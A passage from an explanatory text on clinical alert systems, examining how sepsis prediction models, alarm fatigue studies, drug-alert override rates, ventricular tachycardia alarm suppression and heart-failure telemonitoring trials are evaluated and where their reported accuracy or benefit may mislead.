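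Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, but outside evaluations were disappointing. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, cite a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports areas under the curve from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests. One likely fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could warn staff about infections they had already begun to treat.

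Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The new model was better at every site, but most of the visits it flagged were still false alarms.

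The 60% also overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

A patient without sepsis may still have needed attention. Shashikumar and colleagues studied this with COMPOSER-LLM, a system they tested in two emergency departments in San Diego. An existing model calculates a risk score every hour, and the system raises an alert if the score is high. If the score is in an uncertain middle band, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 other conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and internal bleeding. The system then alerts only if sepsis is among the five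 most likely diagnoses and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. Checking the notes raised the positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2% in live data, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%.

Two physicians then read the charts of 50 patients whose alerts counted as false. They agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went off. If the 50 are typical and alerts for suspected bacterial infections count as justified, the share of justified alerts rises from 58% to about 84%.

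The 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers judged only whether a bacterial infection was suspected, although the paper's abstract says that these patients had one. The system had also selected many of the patients because their notes suggested an infection, so physicians reading the same charts were likely to agree. If the treating doctor had already recorded the suspicion, the alert was defensible but may have added no new information. Both reviewers co-wrote the paper. They also had no comparison group of patients without alerts, many of whom may also have had a suspected infection.

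The review doesn't show how many of the 50 patients had some other serious illness, because nobody asked the reviewers about this. In a separate analysis of the live data, the tool's five most likely diagnoses included the true one for 73% of the false positives. Some of those patients must have had dangerous conditions, but the paper doesn't report how many.

The accuracy figures also depend on scoring choices. Shashikumar and colleagues counted an alert as correct if a patient with sepsis had it listed anywhere in the top five diagnoses, but counted an alert as false only if sepsis was listed first for a patient who didn't have it. They compare their results with the 12% for Epic's first model, but every patient in their study already had a raised risk score. About one in six of their patients had sepsis, compared with one in 30 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

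### Sound decisions with harmless outcomes

When a patient has a 10% chance of being in danger, an alert will look wrong nine times out of ten, even if raising it was the right decision. A single harmless outcome is therefore almost no evidence against an alert, but reviewers who know the outcome tend to treat it as evidence.

Outcomes are a fairer test of a large group of alerts than of a single alert. Suppose a system raises 200 alerts and 20 of the patients turn out to be in danger. With a trade-off ratio of 20, the threshold is about 5%, so the alerts are worthwhile on average because 10% of them are right. But if 19 of the 20 patients are among the 100 alerts with the highest risk scores, only 1% of the other 100 alerts are right, which is well below the threshold. To find out whether the extra escalations are defensible, investigators should look at the outcomes of the alerts just above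 the threshold rather than the average for all alerts.

Judging alerts by patient outcomes requires a lot of alerts. Sentinel raised 52 actionable alerts that the panel's majority rejected. Suppose each patient had a 2% chance of being in danger, which was enough to justify a phone call in the earlier example. The chance that all 52 would turn out to be fine is 0.98^52, or 35%. So even with perfect follow-up, all 52 calls could easily have looked like mistakes when they were justified. It would take about 150 such alerts for that chance to fall below 5%.

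### Alerts that prevent the event they predict

A sepsis alert is supposed to lead to treatment, and treatment may stop the sepsis from developing. The patient then counts as a false positive, even though the alert worked as intended.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop sepsis without early intervention. The alerting system flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. The table shows how the system's accuracy appears to change as treatment after an alert improves.

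| Share of predicted cases prevented | Sepsis after an alert | Sepsis without an alert | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 30% | 60% |
| One third | 40 | 40 | 20% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 20 | 40 | 10% | 33% |
| All | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The system makes the same predictions in every row. In the last row, it has prevented 60 cases of sepsis but appears worthless. The only sign of its benefit is the drop in total sepsis cases from 100 to 40.

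Live alerts can also make a system look better than it is. A patient counts as septic under the Sepsis-3 criteria only if clinicians order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. Suppose a system flags 200 patients and correctly predicts sepsis in 60 of them, a positive predictive value of 30%. Staff also order cultures and antibiotics for 30 flagged patients who have no infection but whose organ scores have risen for another reason, such as heart failure, so these 30 are counted as septic too. If treatment prevents no cases, the apparent positive predictive value rises to 45%. If treatment prevents a third of the 60 predicted cases, the figure is 35%, and nobody looking at the totals could tell that 30 of the 70 patients counted as septic had no infection.

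Wong and colleagues recognise this problem, because Epic's new model was already alerting staff while they tested it. They point out that the rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years and that the sites had replaced one alerting model with another. This check is reasonable, but the first model's alerts were running in those earlier years. The stable rate therefore suggests that the new model had no large additional effect on the labels, while leaving open whether alerts from either model affected them.

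### Silent running before launch

The simplest remedy is to run the system on real patients before launch and hide its alerts from the staff. Since nobody can act on the alerts, they can't prevent the event or change how clinicians label it. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes such a run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Over six months and 1,052 admissions, a model predicted how long each child would stay, and the researchers stored its predictions where clinicians couldn't see them.

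Running a model silently also reveals faults that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. On live patients, its area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the scan format had changed. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke University's health innovation institute routinely runs a silent phase before any model goes live.

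Hospitals have to run a model silently before they depend on its alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both Epic models silently side by side, but their hospitals were already using one for patient care. COMPOSER-LLM ran silently, but its predecessor had already been deployed in two emergency departments of the same health system. If the predecessor's alerts were still on, staff were responding to many of the same patients, which could have affected the results of the silent run.

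Patients still get ordinary care when alerts are hidden. A nurse may notice the problem an hour after the hidden alert and call a doctor, who prevents the sepsis. The alert then counts as false even though the danger was real. Researchers can reduce this error by checking whether patients with hidden alerts later got urgent treatment for the same problem and reporting those cases separately.

They can also check whether an alert came before clinicians had noticed anything. Wong and colleagues moved the event time earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which clinicians use when they suspect sepsis. The new model's area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly predicted sepsis, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. This lead time is better evidence of usefulness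 than accuracy alone, but it covers only patients who went on to meet the sepsis criteria. Patients whose early treatment kept them from meeting those criteria still count as false positives.

A silent run also raises an ethical problem, because the system may correctly flag a patient in danger when no clinician can see the alert. Investigators can limit the harm by keeping the run short and agreeing beforehand to tell staff when a patient's risk reaches an extreme level. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026), a review, recommends following the silent phase with a study in which clinicians see the output, since only that can show whether decisions and outcomes improve.

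### How long to wait for the event

Whether an alert on Monday morning counts as a hit for sepsis on Wednesday depends on the time window. Shashikumar and colleagues designed their system to predict sepsis four hours ahead but counted an alert as correct if sepsis began within the next 48 hours. Wong and colleagues used three windows to score the same set of predictions from Epic's model. That model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and in the table, every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert.

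| Sepsis must begin within | Alerts that were correct | Alerts to check for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| 12 hours | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| The rest of the hospital stay | 13–26% | 4–8 |

The longest window makes the alerts look several times more accurate without changing any of them. It also counts alerts that may have been correct only by chance. At Oregon Health & Science University, a quarter of the correctly flagged sepsis patients had their first alert more than 81 hours before the sepsis began. Some of those early alerts may have detected a real vulnerability, but others probably concerned a different problem that happened to precede an infection.

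When each patient is counted once, a single high score is enough to flag the whole stay. A patient who stays for three weeks gets about 2,000 scores, while one who goes home after three hours gets 12. Long-stay patients therefore have many more chances to trigger an alert and more time to develop sepsis, so some of the apparent accuracy may reflect only the length of their stay.

The right window for counting outcomes depends on what the alert asks staff to do. If a nurse is supposed to examine the patient now, sepsis three days later is weak support for the alert. If the alert puts the patient on a list for closer observation, the whole stay may be a fair window, as Wong and colleagues suggest. Among the office patients with very high blood pressure described at the start, counting major cardiovascular events over six months instead of one week would make nine times as many alerts appear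 justified. Most of those later events support adjusting medication at the next appointment but do little to justify a phone call within the hour.

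## What repeated false alarms do to staff and services

Following up a patient shows whether an alert about them was right, but the alert can also affect other patients. In the queue example, needless calls took up nurses' time while other patients waited. Needless alerts can also cause alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response from staff who have had many alerts that needed no action. If this effect is large, the burden of an extra escalation goes beyond the ten minutes it takes to answer, and a service should accept fewer of them. Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue comes from filming staff at work and from electronic record logs.

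### Alarms and response times at the bedside

In *Intensive care unit alarms*, Siebig, Kuhls and colleagues (2010) recorded 5,934 alarms in 982 hours at a university hospital, about six an hour. A physician who watched the videos considered 885 of them (15%) clinically relevant. About 40% were technical errors that did not reflect the patient's condition, mostly caused by someone handling the patient or the equipment. The other 45% were accurate but unimportant, so removing every technical error would raise the relevant share only to about 25%. These percentages all depend on one physician's judgement.

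More recent alarm rates are similar. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, which covers eight Berlin intensive care units between 2019 and 2021, gives a median of 119 alarms per patient per day, or about five an hour.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) studied whether such numbers slow nurses down. They placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. An alarm counted as actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Only 12.9% of the alarms for clinical conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward.

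The researchers then timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours. The table gives their modelled response times, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
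|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes (1.9–3.8) | 7.7 minutes (6.3–9.1) |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes (4.0–6.7) | 11.5 minutes (9.6–13.3) |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes (4.3–12.7) | 15.6 minutes (11.0–20.1) |

The raw times on the ward, however, differed mainly in the longest waits. After 80 or more non-actionable alarms, nurses reached half of new alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after few alarms. But a quarter of new alarms went at least 57.6 minutes without a response, compared with 17.8 minutes. This difference rests on 58 alarms, which probably came from very few children, since only about 5% of patients had alarm rates that high.

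Slower responses may have causes other than fatigue. A nurse who has checked on a wriggling baby 80 times has learned that this baby's alarms rarely matter, and may sensibly finish with another patient first. The alarm messages sent to nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a baby's record of false alarms was some of the best information they had. The children with the most alarms may also have had the busiest nurses. Bonafide and colleagues had too few patients and nurses to adjust for such differences, and they describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue rather than proof of it.

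A larger study at the same hospital suggests that nurses can often tell which alarms matter. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, it covered 551 hours, 100 children and 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that nurses responded to the 50 actionable alarms in about a minute on average. The overall response time can therefore be long even when nurses respond quickly to patients in danger. Still, 50 alarms are too few to rule out occasional serious neglect. If nurses badly neglected one critical alarm in every hundred, a sample of 50 would contain no such case 61% of the time.

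### Reminders in electronic records

Electronic records interrupt clinicians with drug alerts and reminders about vaccines, cancer screening or diabetes tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

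The researchers compared two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. They found some support for overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which overload doesn't predict.

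Desensitisation had less support, because acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time among the 46 clinicians who received them. But Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Adding useless reminders lowers the acceptance rate even if clinicians behave exactly as before, so the 30% fall may not reflect a change in behavior. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If she then gets a fourth reminder that nobody would ever accept, her rate drops to 15%, a fall of 25%, although she still accepts 0.6 per visit. The confidence interval for the estimated fall runs from 18% to 40%, which includes 25%, so the data can't establish whether clinicians had started to ignore reminders they would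 once have accepted. If the true fall is 30%, they had, but only slightly, since the clinician in this example would accept 14% of her four reminders, or 0.56 per visit.

A hospital that surveyed its staff about alert fatigue could give its worst alerts a good score. Some of the people interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they didn't rely on them.

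### What an override rate shows

A prescriber overrides an alert by leaving the order unchanged. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found override rates of 46% to 96%. Where reviewers assessed the overrides, they judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate.

A high override rate could mean that the alerts are bad, that the staff are careless, or both. The table compares four groups of alerts. The first comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014), the second from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the third from a Boston hospital whose results EHRIntelligence summarised, and the fourth from a Seoul study, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues,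 2022).

| Alerts | Override rate | Reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney-related drug alerts, outpatients | 78% | 29% |
| Drug interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% |
| Kidney-related dose changes, hospital inpatients | 100% | 91% |
| Mostly dose alerts, emergency department | 93% | 96% |

Prescribers overrode every one of the Boston dose-change alerts, and reviewers thought nearly all of those overrides were right. The outpatient doctors overrode fewer kidney alerts but were usually wrong to do so. The primary care study deliberately sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and even so, two-thirds of their overrides were appropriate. Appropriateness also varies within a single health system. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts,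 in which 92% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate but only 12% of kidney alert overrides were. A hospital that wants fewer interruptions could start by trimming the allergy alerts, but it would be a mistake to trim the kidney alerts just because doctors ignore them.

Park and colleagues used a framework developed by McCoy, in which reviewers judge the alert and the physician's response separately. They applied it to 382 alerts for 20 drugs that physicians often overrode. The alerts appeared beside the order and needed no reply.

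| | Right response | Wrong response | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Physicians responded correctly to 353 of the 382 alerts (92%), but almost all of those were irrelevant alerts that they rightly overrode. They responded correctly to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. They also responded wrongly to 8 irrelevant alerts, apparently by following advice that didn't suit the patient. These errors were a direct result of false alarms, and they mean the alerts led to 8 wrong decisions for every 13 right ones.

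Even the override rate takes some care to measure. The hospital's computer log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but reviewers counted an alert as overridden if the physician placed the same order again within 48 hours. By that rule, at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. The reviewers' judgements of whether a response was appropriate are less reliable. Their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.28), perhaps because the system didn't ask physicians for their reasons. Reviewers agreed far better (0.79 to 0.97) in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, usually by applying detailed written criteria. As with clinician panels, shared criteria make reviewers consistent, but the criteria may still be wrong.

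### From slower responses to harmed patients

Slower responses and lower acceptance have been observed. The claim that false alarms cause them is an inference, and the claim that later patients are harmed as a result is a further inference. Bonafide and colleagues measured only how long nurses took to respond, so their results can't show whether a delay harmed any of the children.

Drug alerts provide some evidence for the last step. Five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for injuries from the drug, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. This shows that ignoring a valid alert is dangerous, but not that prescribers ignored it because they had seen so many false ones.

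The evidence on deaths comes mostly from incident reports. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that the FDA and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have both attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. *Just a Nuisance*, a paper from Philips, which sells patient monitors, cites 216 reports of alarm-related deaths filed with the FDA between 2005 and 2010. "Alarm-related" can also cover cases where someone switched off a monitor or set it wrongly. Such reports show that patients have died when alarms failed to bring help, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many deaths went unreported or how many alarms staff answered in time.

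*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that the effects of alerting were mainly negative in 30 of 48 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. These counts don't measure the size of the effect. Some staff ignored the alarms, and some services disabled them or avoided using them because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Disabling an alarm removes its true alerts along with the false ones.

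Even a small effect on later responses would change the alert threshold. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 needless calls, counting only the time and worry that a call causes. Each false alarm then does 0.02 times the harm of a miss. If it also lowers the chance that staff reach one later emergency in time by 1 percentage point, that adds another 0.01. The trade-off ratio falls from 50 to about 33, and the alert threshold rises from 2% to 3%. If the chance falls by only 0.1 of a point, the ratio is still about 48. None of the studies above measured this reduction, so a service that cites alarm fatigue as a reason to raise its threshold is guessing how large the reduction is.

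### Costs to patients and services

Staff time is the easiest effect of false alarms to measure. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, repeats an estimate, probably a rough one, that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. The same passage gives 150 to 400 alarms per patient, well above the Berlin median of 119 a day. It also reports that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or insignificant, but these may take up a smaller share of nurses' response time, because silencing a false alarm usually takes less time than treating a patient.

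In the home programme, the fixed rule raised 96 more false alarms than Sentinel on one day's readings. If each led to a ten-minute call, they would occupy two more nurses for a full shift.

False alarms also affect intensive care patients by adding to the noise around them. *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* reports an average noise level of 71.9 decibels, comparable to a vacuum cleaner, with peaks of 96 decibels. Many of the loud sounds come from equipment near the patient's ears. Alarms are only part of that noise, but the paper describes them as harmful to patients' psychological wellbeing.

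For a patient at home, the harm of a false alarm depends mostly on what the escalation leads to. A phone call may cause an anxious hour. Advice to go to an emergency department can mean travel, a long wait, a bill and tests with their own risks, and the visit also lengthens the wait for everyone else there. Counting false alarms treats these outcomes as equal. To measure the harm of its overtriage, a service should record what followed each false escalation, including visits, tests and admissions, and use those figures to set the harm of a false alarm in the threshold formula.

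### Three kinds of alarm on the same patients

One way to spare staff is to use a different kind of alarm. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared three kinds in 526 acutely ill patients who were receiving hospital care at home:

- Threshold alarms, which clinical teams set for heart rate, breathing rate and falls.
- The National Early Warning Score, which combines several vital signs into one number.
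- A machine-learning alarm that looks for unusual patterns in heart rate, breathing rate and activity.

The researchers counted an alarm as useful if the record showed a change in the patient's care. By that measure, 7.3% of the threshold alarms were useful, compared with 18.1% of the machine-learning alarms and 24.7% of the score alarms. The researchers concluded that the score and machine-learning alarms could reduce fatigue while improving the recognition of important events.

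The number of alarms clearly fell, but a higher share of useful alarms doesn't mean staff learn of more problems. Readers can use the published rates to calculate how many alarms each method would produce in 100 patient-days.

| Alarm | Total | Useful | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning score | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Machine learning | 77 | 14 | 63 |
| Thresholds | 317 | 23 | 294 |

Compared with the score, machine learning adds 11 useful alarms and 54 false ones, or about 5 false alarms for each useful one. Compared with machine learning, the thresholds add 9 useful alarms and 231 false ones, or about 25 for each. A service that would accept 10 false alarms to get one more useful alarm should choose machine learning, and one that would accept 50 should keep the thresholds.

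These counts may make the threshold alarms look more useful than they were, because an alarm can sound several times for the same problem. If staff were acting on the threshold alarms at the time, they could also have prompted some of the changes in care that made them count as useful. None of the three methods was good at identifying patients who met the study's combined measure of safety events. The area under the curve was 0.557 for thresholds, 0.578 for the score and 0.656 for machine learning, where 0.5 is chance. Biofourmis funded the study.

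### Silencing alarms within a stated limit

Another approach is to keep the existing alarm system and filter out alarms that are probably false. Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, describes a calculation that waiting until a problem had lasted 19 seconds would eliminate 67% of ineffective and ignored alarms. But this rule would also silence alarms for real events shorter than 19 seconds and delay all other real alarms by 19 seconds. Before adopting any filter, a hospital needs to know how many real alarms it would lose.

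Syed and Yasaei set a limit on that loss in their September 2026 study of alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Their data contain 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, of which experts had labelled 71% false. A model reads the heart tracing, together with the pulse or blood pressure waveform where there is one, and estimates the probability that the alarm is genuine. The system then does one of three things:

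- Retain: if the probability is high, the alarm stands.
- Suppress: if the probability is low, the system silences the alarm.
- Defer: if the probability is in between, the system marks the alarm for review.

No more than 5% of the suppressed alarms may be genuine, with 95% confidence. To choose a cut-off for suppression, the researchers tried many candidates on a separate set of labelled alarms. For each one, they counted the suppressed alarms and the genuine ones among them, then calculated an upper bound on the true share that were genuine. They kept the cut-off that suppressed the most false alarms while its upper bound was no higher than 5%.

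Testing many candidate rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so each has to meet a stricter standard. If the researchers tested only one cut-off, it would pass after suppressing 59 alarms with no genuine ones among them, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Their main search covered 885 combinations of settings, which raises the requirement to 191. A finer search can therefore find a better rule that doesn't meet the stricter standard.

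On the data set's official test portion, which has 137 genuine alarms and 345 false ones, the simpler version of the system suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones. Across three training runs, it suppressed 2, 3 and 1 genuine alarms. It therefore suppressed about 130 false alarms for each genuine one, which is an attractive trade-off unless a hospital considers a missed ventricular tachycardia worse than 130 false alarms.

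The guarantee allows much more harm than that. The system suppressed about 260 alarms in each run. If 5% of them had been genuine, it would have stayed within the limit while silencing 13 of the 137 genuine alarms, or nearly one in ten. Clinicians would probably want a limit on the share of genuine alarms silenced, but the 5% limits only the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. The guarantee also doesn't cover deferred alarms. Deferral is harmless if these alarms sound as usual until someone reviews them, but if they stay silent, a patient with a dangerous rhythm has to wait for a reviewer.

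The results were weaker when Syed and Yasaei divided the data in other ways. They split all 5,037 alarms into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training three times for each. The simpler system had a cut-off that passed in 14 of the 15 runs and suppressed 57.3% of the false alarms on average. When they chose the cut-off on one set of alarms and checked it on another, it passed in only 6 of the 15 runs, and in 2 of the 3 runs on the official split. When they used the full search of 885 combinations, only 1 of the 15 runs passed.

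A rule can fail this check without being dangerous. Choosing and checking rules on separate alarms leaves about half as many for the check, so the upper bound is higher and often exceeds 5% even when few of the suppressed alarms are genuine. When no rule passes, the system suppresses nothing. The researchers estimate that the full search would need about 4,000 labelled alarms to pass in every run, but only 1,555 were available. Letting the data determine how fine a search to use raised the number of certified runs from 1 to 8 of 15, though the researchers devised this method after seeing the first one fail.

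The statistics also assume that each alarm is independent, but the alarms come from 2,260 recordings, so many share a patient and a monitor. The data set excludes alarms that the experts couldn't label with confidence, so a hospital's own alarms will probably be harder to sort.

A system can also meet an overall limit while doing worse on one group of alarms. In the five-part test, 2.9% of suppressed alarms were genuine when all the waveforms were available (180 of 6,133). This rose to 7.5% (16 of 213), above the limit, when there was no usable pulse or blood pressure waveform. Only 6% of alarms fall in that group, so a hospital could leave those alarms switched on and lose little of the benefit.

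## Trials: whether more alerting helps patients

A service can keep its false alarms within a stated limit without knowing whether its alerts help anyone. Alerts help patients overall only if somebody responds, the response works, and the time it takes doesn't do more harm to others than the response does good. A randomised trial tests all of this together. Investigators randomly assign patients, wards or hospitals to have alerts or not, then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never triggered an alert.

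In a trial, nobody has to label alerts true or false. An alert that prevents a stroke would look like a false alarm in an accuracy study, but a trial would record one fewer stroke. The results also reflect complications from needless tests and, if each group has its own staff, slower responses caused by alarm fatigue. However, investigators learn only about the policy as a whole, which includes the alerts, the people who answer them and whatever those people can do for the patient.

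### Home monitoring in heart failure

People with heart failure often retain fluid for days before they need hospital care, so weighing them daily might give early warning. Three large trials tested monitoring programmes based on this idea, and only one found a benefit.

*Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure* (Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues, 2010) reports the Tele-HF trial. Monitored patients phoned an automated line every day and keyed in their weight and symptoms. Certain answers were flagged, and staff at the patient's cardiology practice had to contact every patient with a flag. Within six months, 52.3% of monitored patients and 51.5% of unmonitored patients had died or been readmitted to hospital, a difference of 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 5.6).

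Ong, Romano and colleagues (2016) designed the BEAT-HF trial, reported in *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring After Discharge of Hospitalized Patients*, partly to fix the problems of Tele-HF. Scales and blood pressure monitors sent readings automatically, and nurses at a central call centre phoned anyone whose readings crossed a threshold. The nurses also scheduled nine coaching calls with each patient. Readmissions within six months were no lower with monitoring (50.8%) than without it (49.2%). The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in two groups, was 1.03 (interval 0.88 to 1.20), where 1 means no difference.

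The German TIM-HF2 trial added a daily heart tracing and oxygen reading, and a centre with a physician available day and night. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) reports that monitored patients lost about 18 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular hospital stays, compared with about 24 for the other patients (ratio 0.80, interval 0.65 to 1.00). The table compares the three trials, and some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

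| | Tele-HF | BEAT-HF | TIM-HF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 1,653 | 1,437 | 1,538 |
| Typical age | 61 | 73 | 70 |
| Last hospital stay for heart failure | Within 30 days | Current | Within 12 months |
| Length of follow-up | 6 months | 6 months | About 12 months |
| Who read the data | Practice staff, on weekdays | Call-centre nurses, daily | Physicians and nurses, day and night |
| Use of the system | 55% still calling at least three times a week at the end | 55% more than half adherent in the first month | 97% at least 70% adherent |
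| Median workload per patient per month | 3.5 flags | 3.7 flags | 3.0 case reviews |
| Deaths with and without monitoring | 11.1% and 11.4% | 14.0% and 15.8% | 8.0% and 11.5% |
| Hazard ratio for death | 0.97 (0.73–1.30) | 0.88 (0.67–1.15) | 0.70 (0.50–0.96) |

The TIM-HF2 result is encouraging but not secure. The analysis left out 31 people randomly assigned to monitoring, mostly because their monitoring never started, but only 2 from the other group. More monitored patients also withdrew early. When the investigators followed survival to day 393 for everyone in the analysis, the estimate for death became 0.74, with an interval of 0.54 to 1.02, which includes no effect. *A Cross-Sectoral Telemedicine Network*, a later German study, reported that the benefit was no longer detectable a year after the monitoring stopped. One would expect this if the daily attention had helped, but also if the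 original result was partly luck.

In BEAT-HF, a chance difference in deaths looked like a benefit of monitoring. Within 30 days, 3.4% of monitored patients had died, compared with 5.4% of the others, and the difference was statistically significant after adjustment. When Ong and colleagues checked the timing of the deaths, they found that the difference came from patients who died in hospital before they could go home and use the equipment.

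### Did unfiltered alerts sink the earlier trials?

A popular explanation for the different results is that the earlier programmes passed raw alerts to busy clinicians, whereas in TIM-HF2 experts sorted the alerts. *Digital Medicine in the Management of Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, offers a broader explanation, that TIM-HF2 worked because staff monitored patients continuously, had a plan for responding and adjusted treatment quickly.

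Some of the data fit this. Tele-HF staff had to contact patients about every flag. The TIM-HF2 team reviewed cases 38,694 times but phoned patients about their readings only 4,324 times, or about once for every nine reviews. Its physicians could also do more after a call. They started 3,546 drug changes with the agreement of patients' own doctors. The BEAT-HF nurses could only give advice, alert the patient's doctor or send the patient to hospital.

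But the workload per patient was much the same in all three trials, although a case review isn't quite the same as a flag. The TIM-HF2 software wasn't selective either. It prioritized patients with a systolic pressure above 140, an oxygen level below 94% or a weight gain of more than 1 kg in a day. Two of these are the cut-offs in the fixed rule that raised 148 false alarms on Sentinel's readings. If filtering made the difference, people did the filtering rather than the software.

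BEAT-HF's nurses also looked into each abnormal reading before involving a doctor, but the programme did not reduce readmissions. The first TIM-HF trial is even harder to explain because, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, it had the same kind of specialist centre, open day and night, and found no effect on deaths. Koehler and colleagues then looked for patients who might have benefited, and designed TIM-HF2 for people without major depression who had been in hospital for heart failure within the past year. On that account, the choice of patients mattered more than the handling of alerts.

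The trials' results for death may differ only by chance. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, and a direct comparison of the Tele-HF and TIM-HF2 hazard ratios gives a p-value of about 0.14. Pooling all three trials gives a hazard ratio of about 0.86 (interval 0.72 to 1.01), and chance alone would often produce this much variation among the three results. Monitoring may therefore have had a similar modest effect on deaths in all three trials, which one happened to overestimate and another to underestimate.

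Even if the programmes did differ, nobody randomly assigned patients to one trial or another. TIM-HF2 differed from Tele-HF in its country, decade, patients, equipment, staffing, education and drug treatment. To test the filtering explanation, investigators would have to randomise patients within one programme to have their alerts screened by an expert or not.

TIM-HF2's staffing limits what other services can learn from it. Four physicians and five nurses worked full time in the centre during the day, with two physicians on call at night. Over the whole trial, the centre averaged about 160 monitored patients at a time, out of 765 in total, and about 22 case reviews a day. A team that size hardly ever has a queue, so false alarms would rarely delay anyone's care. NIHR Evidence's *Telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients* describes such a service as likely to be expensive.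 A programme with two nurses and hundreds of readings a day might not get the same result.

### Kidney alerts that were accurate and didn't help

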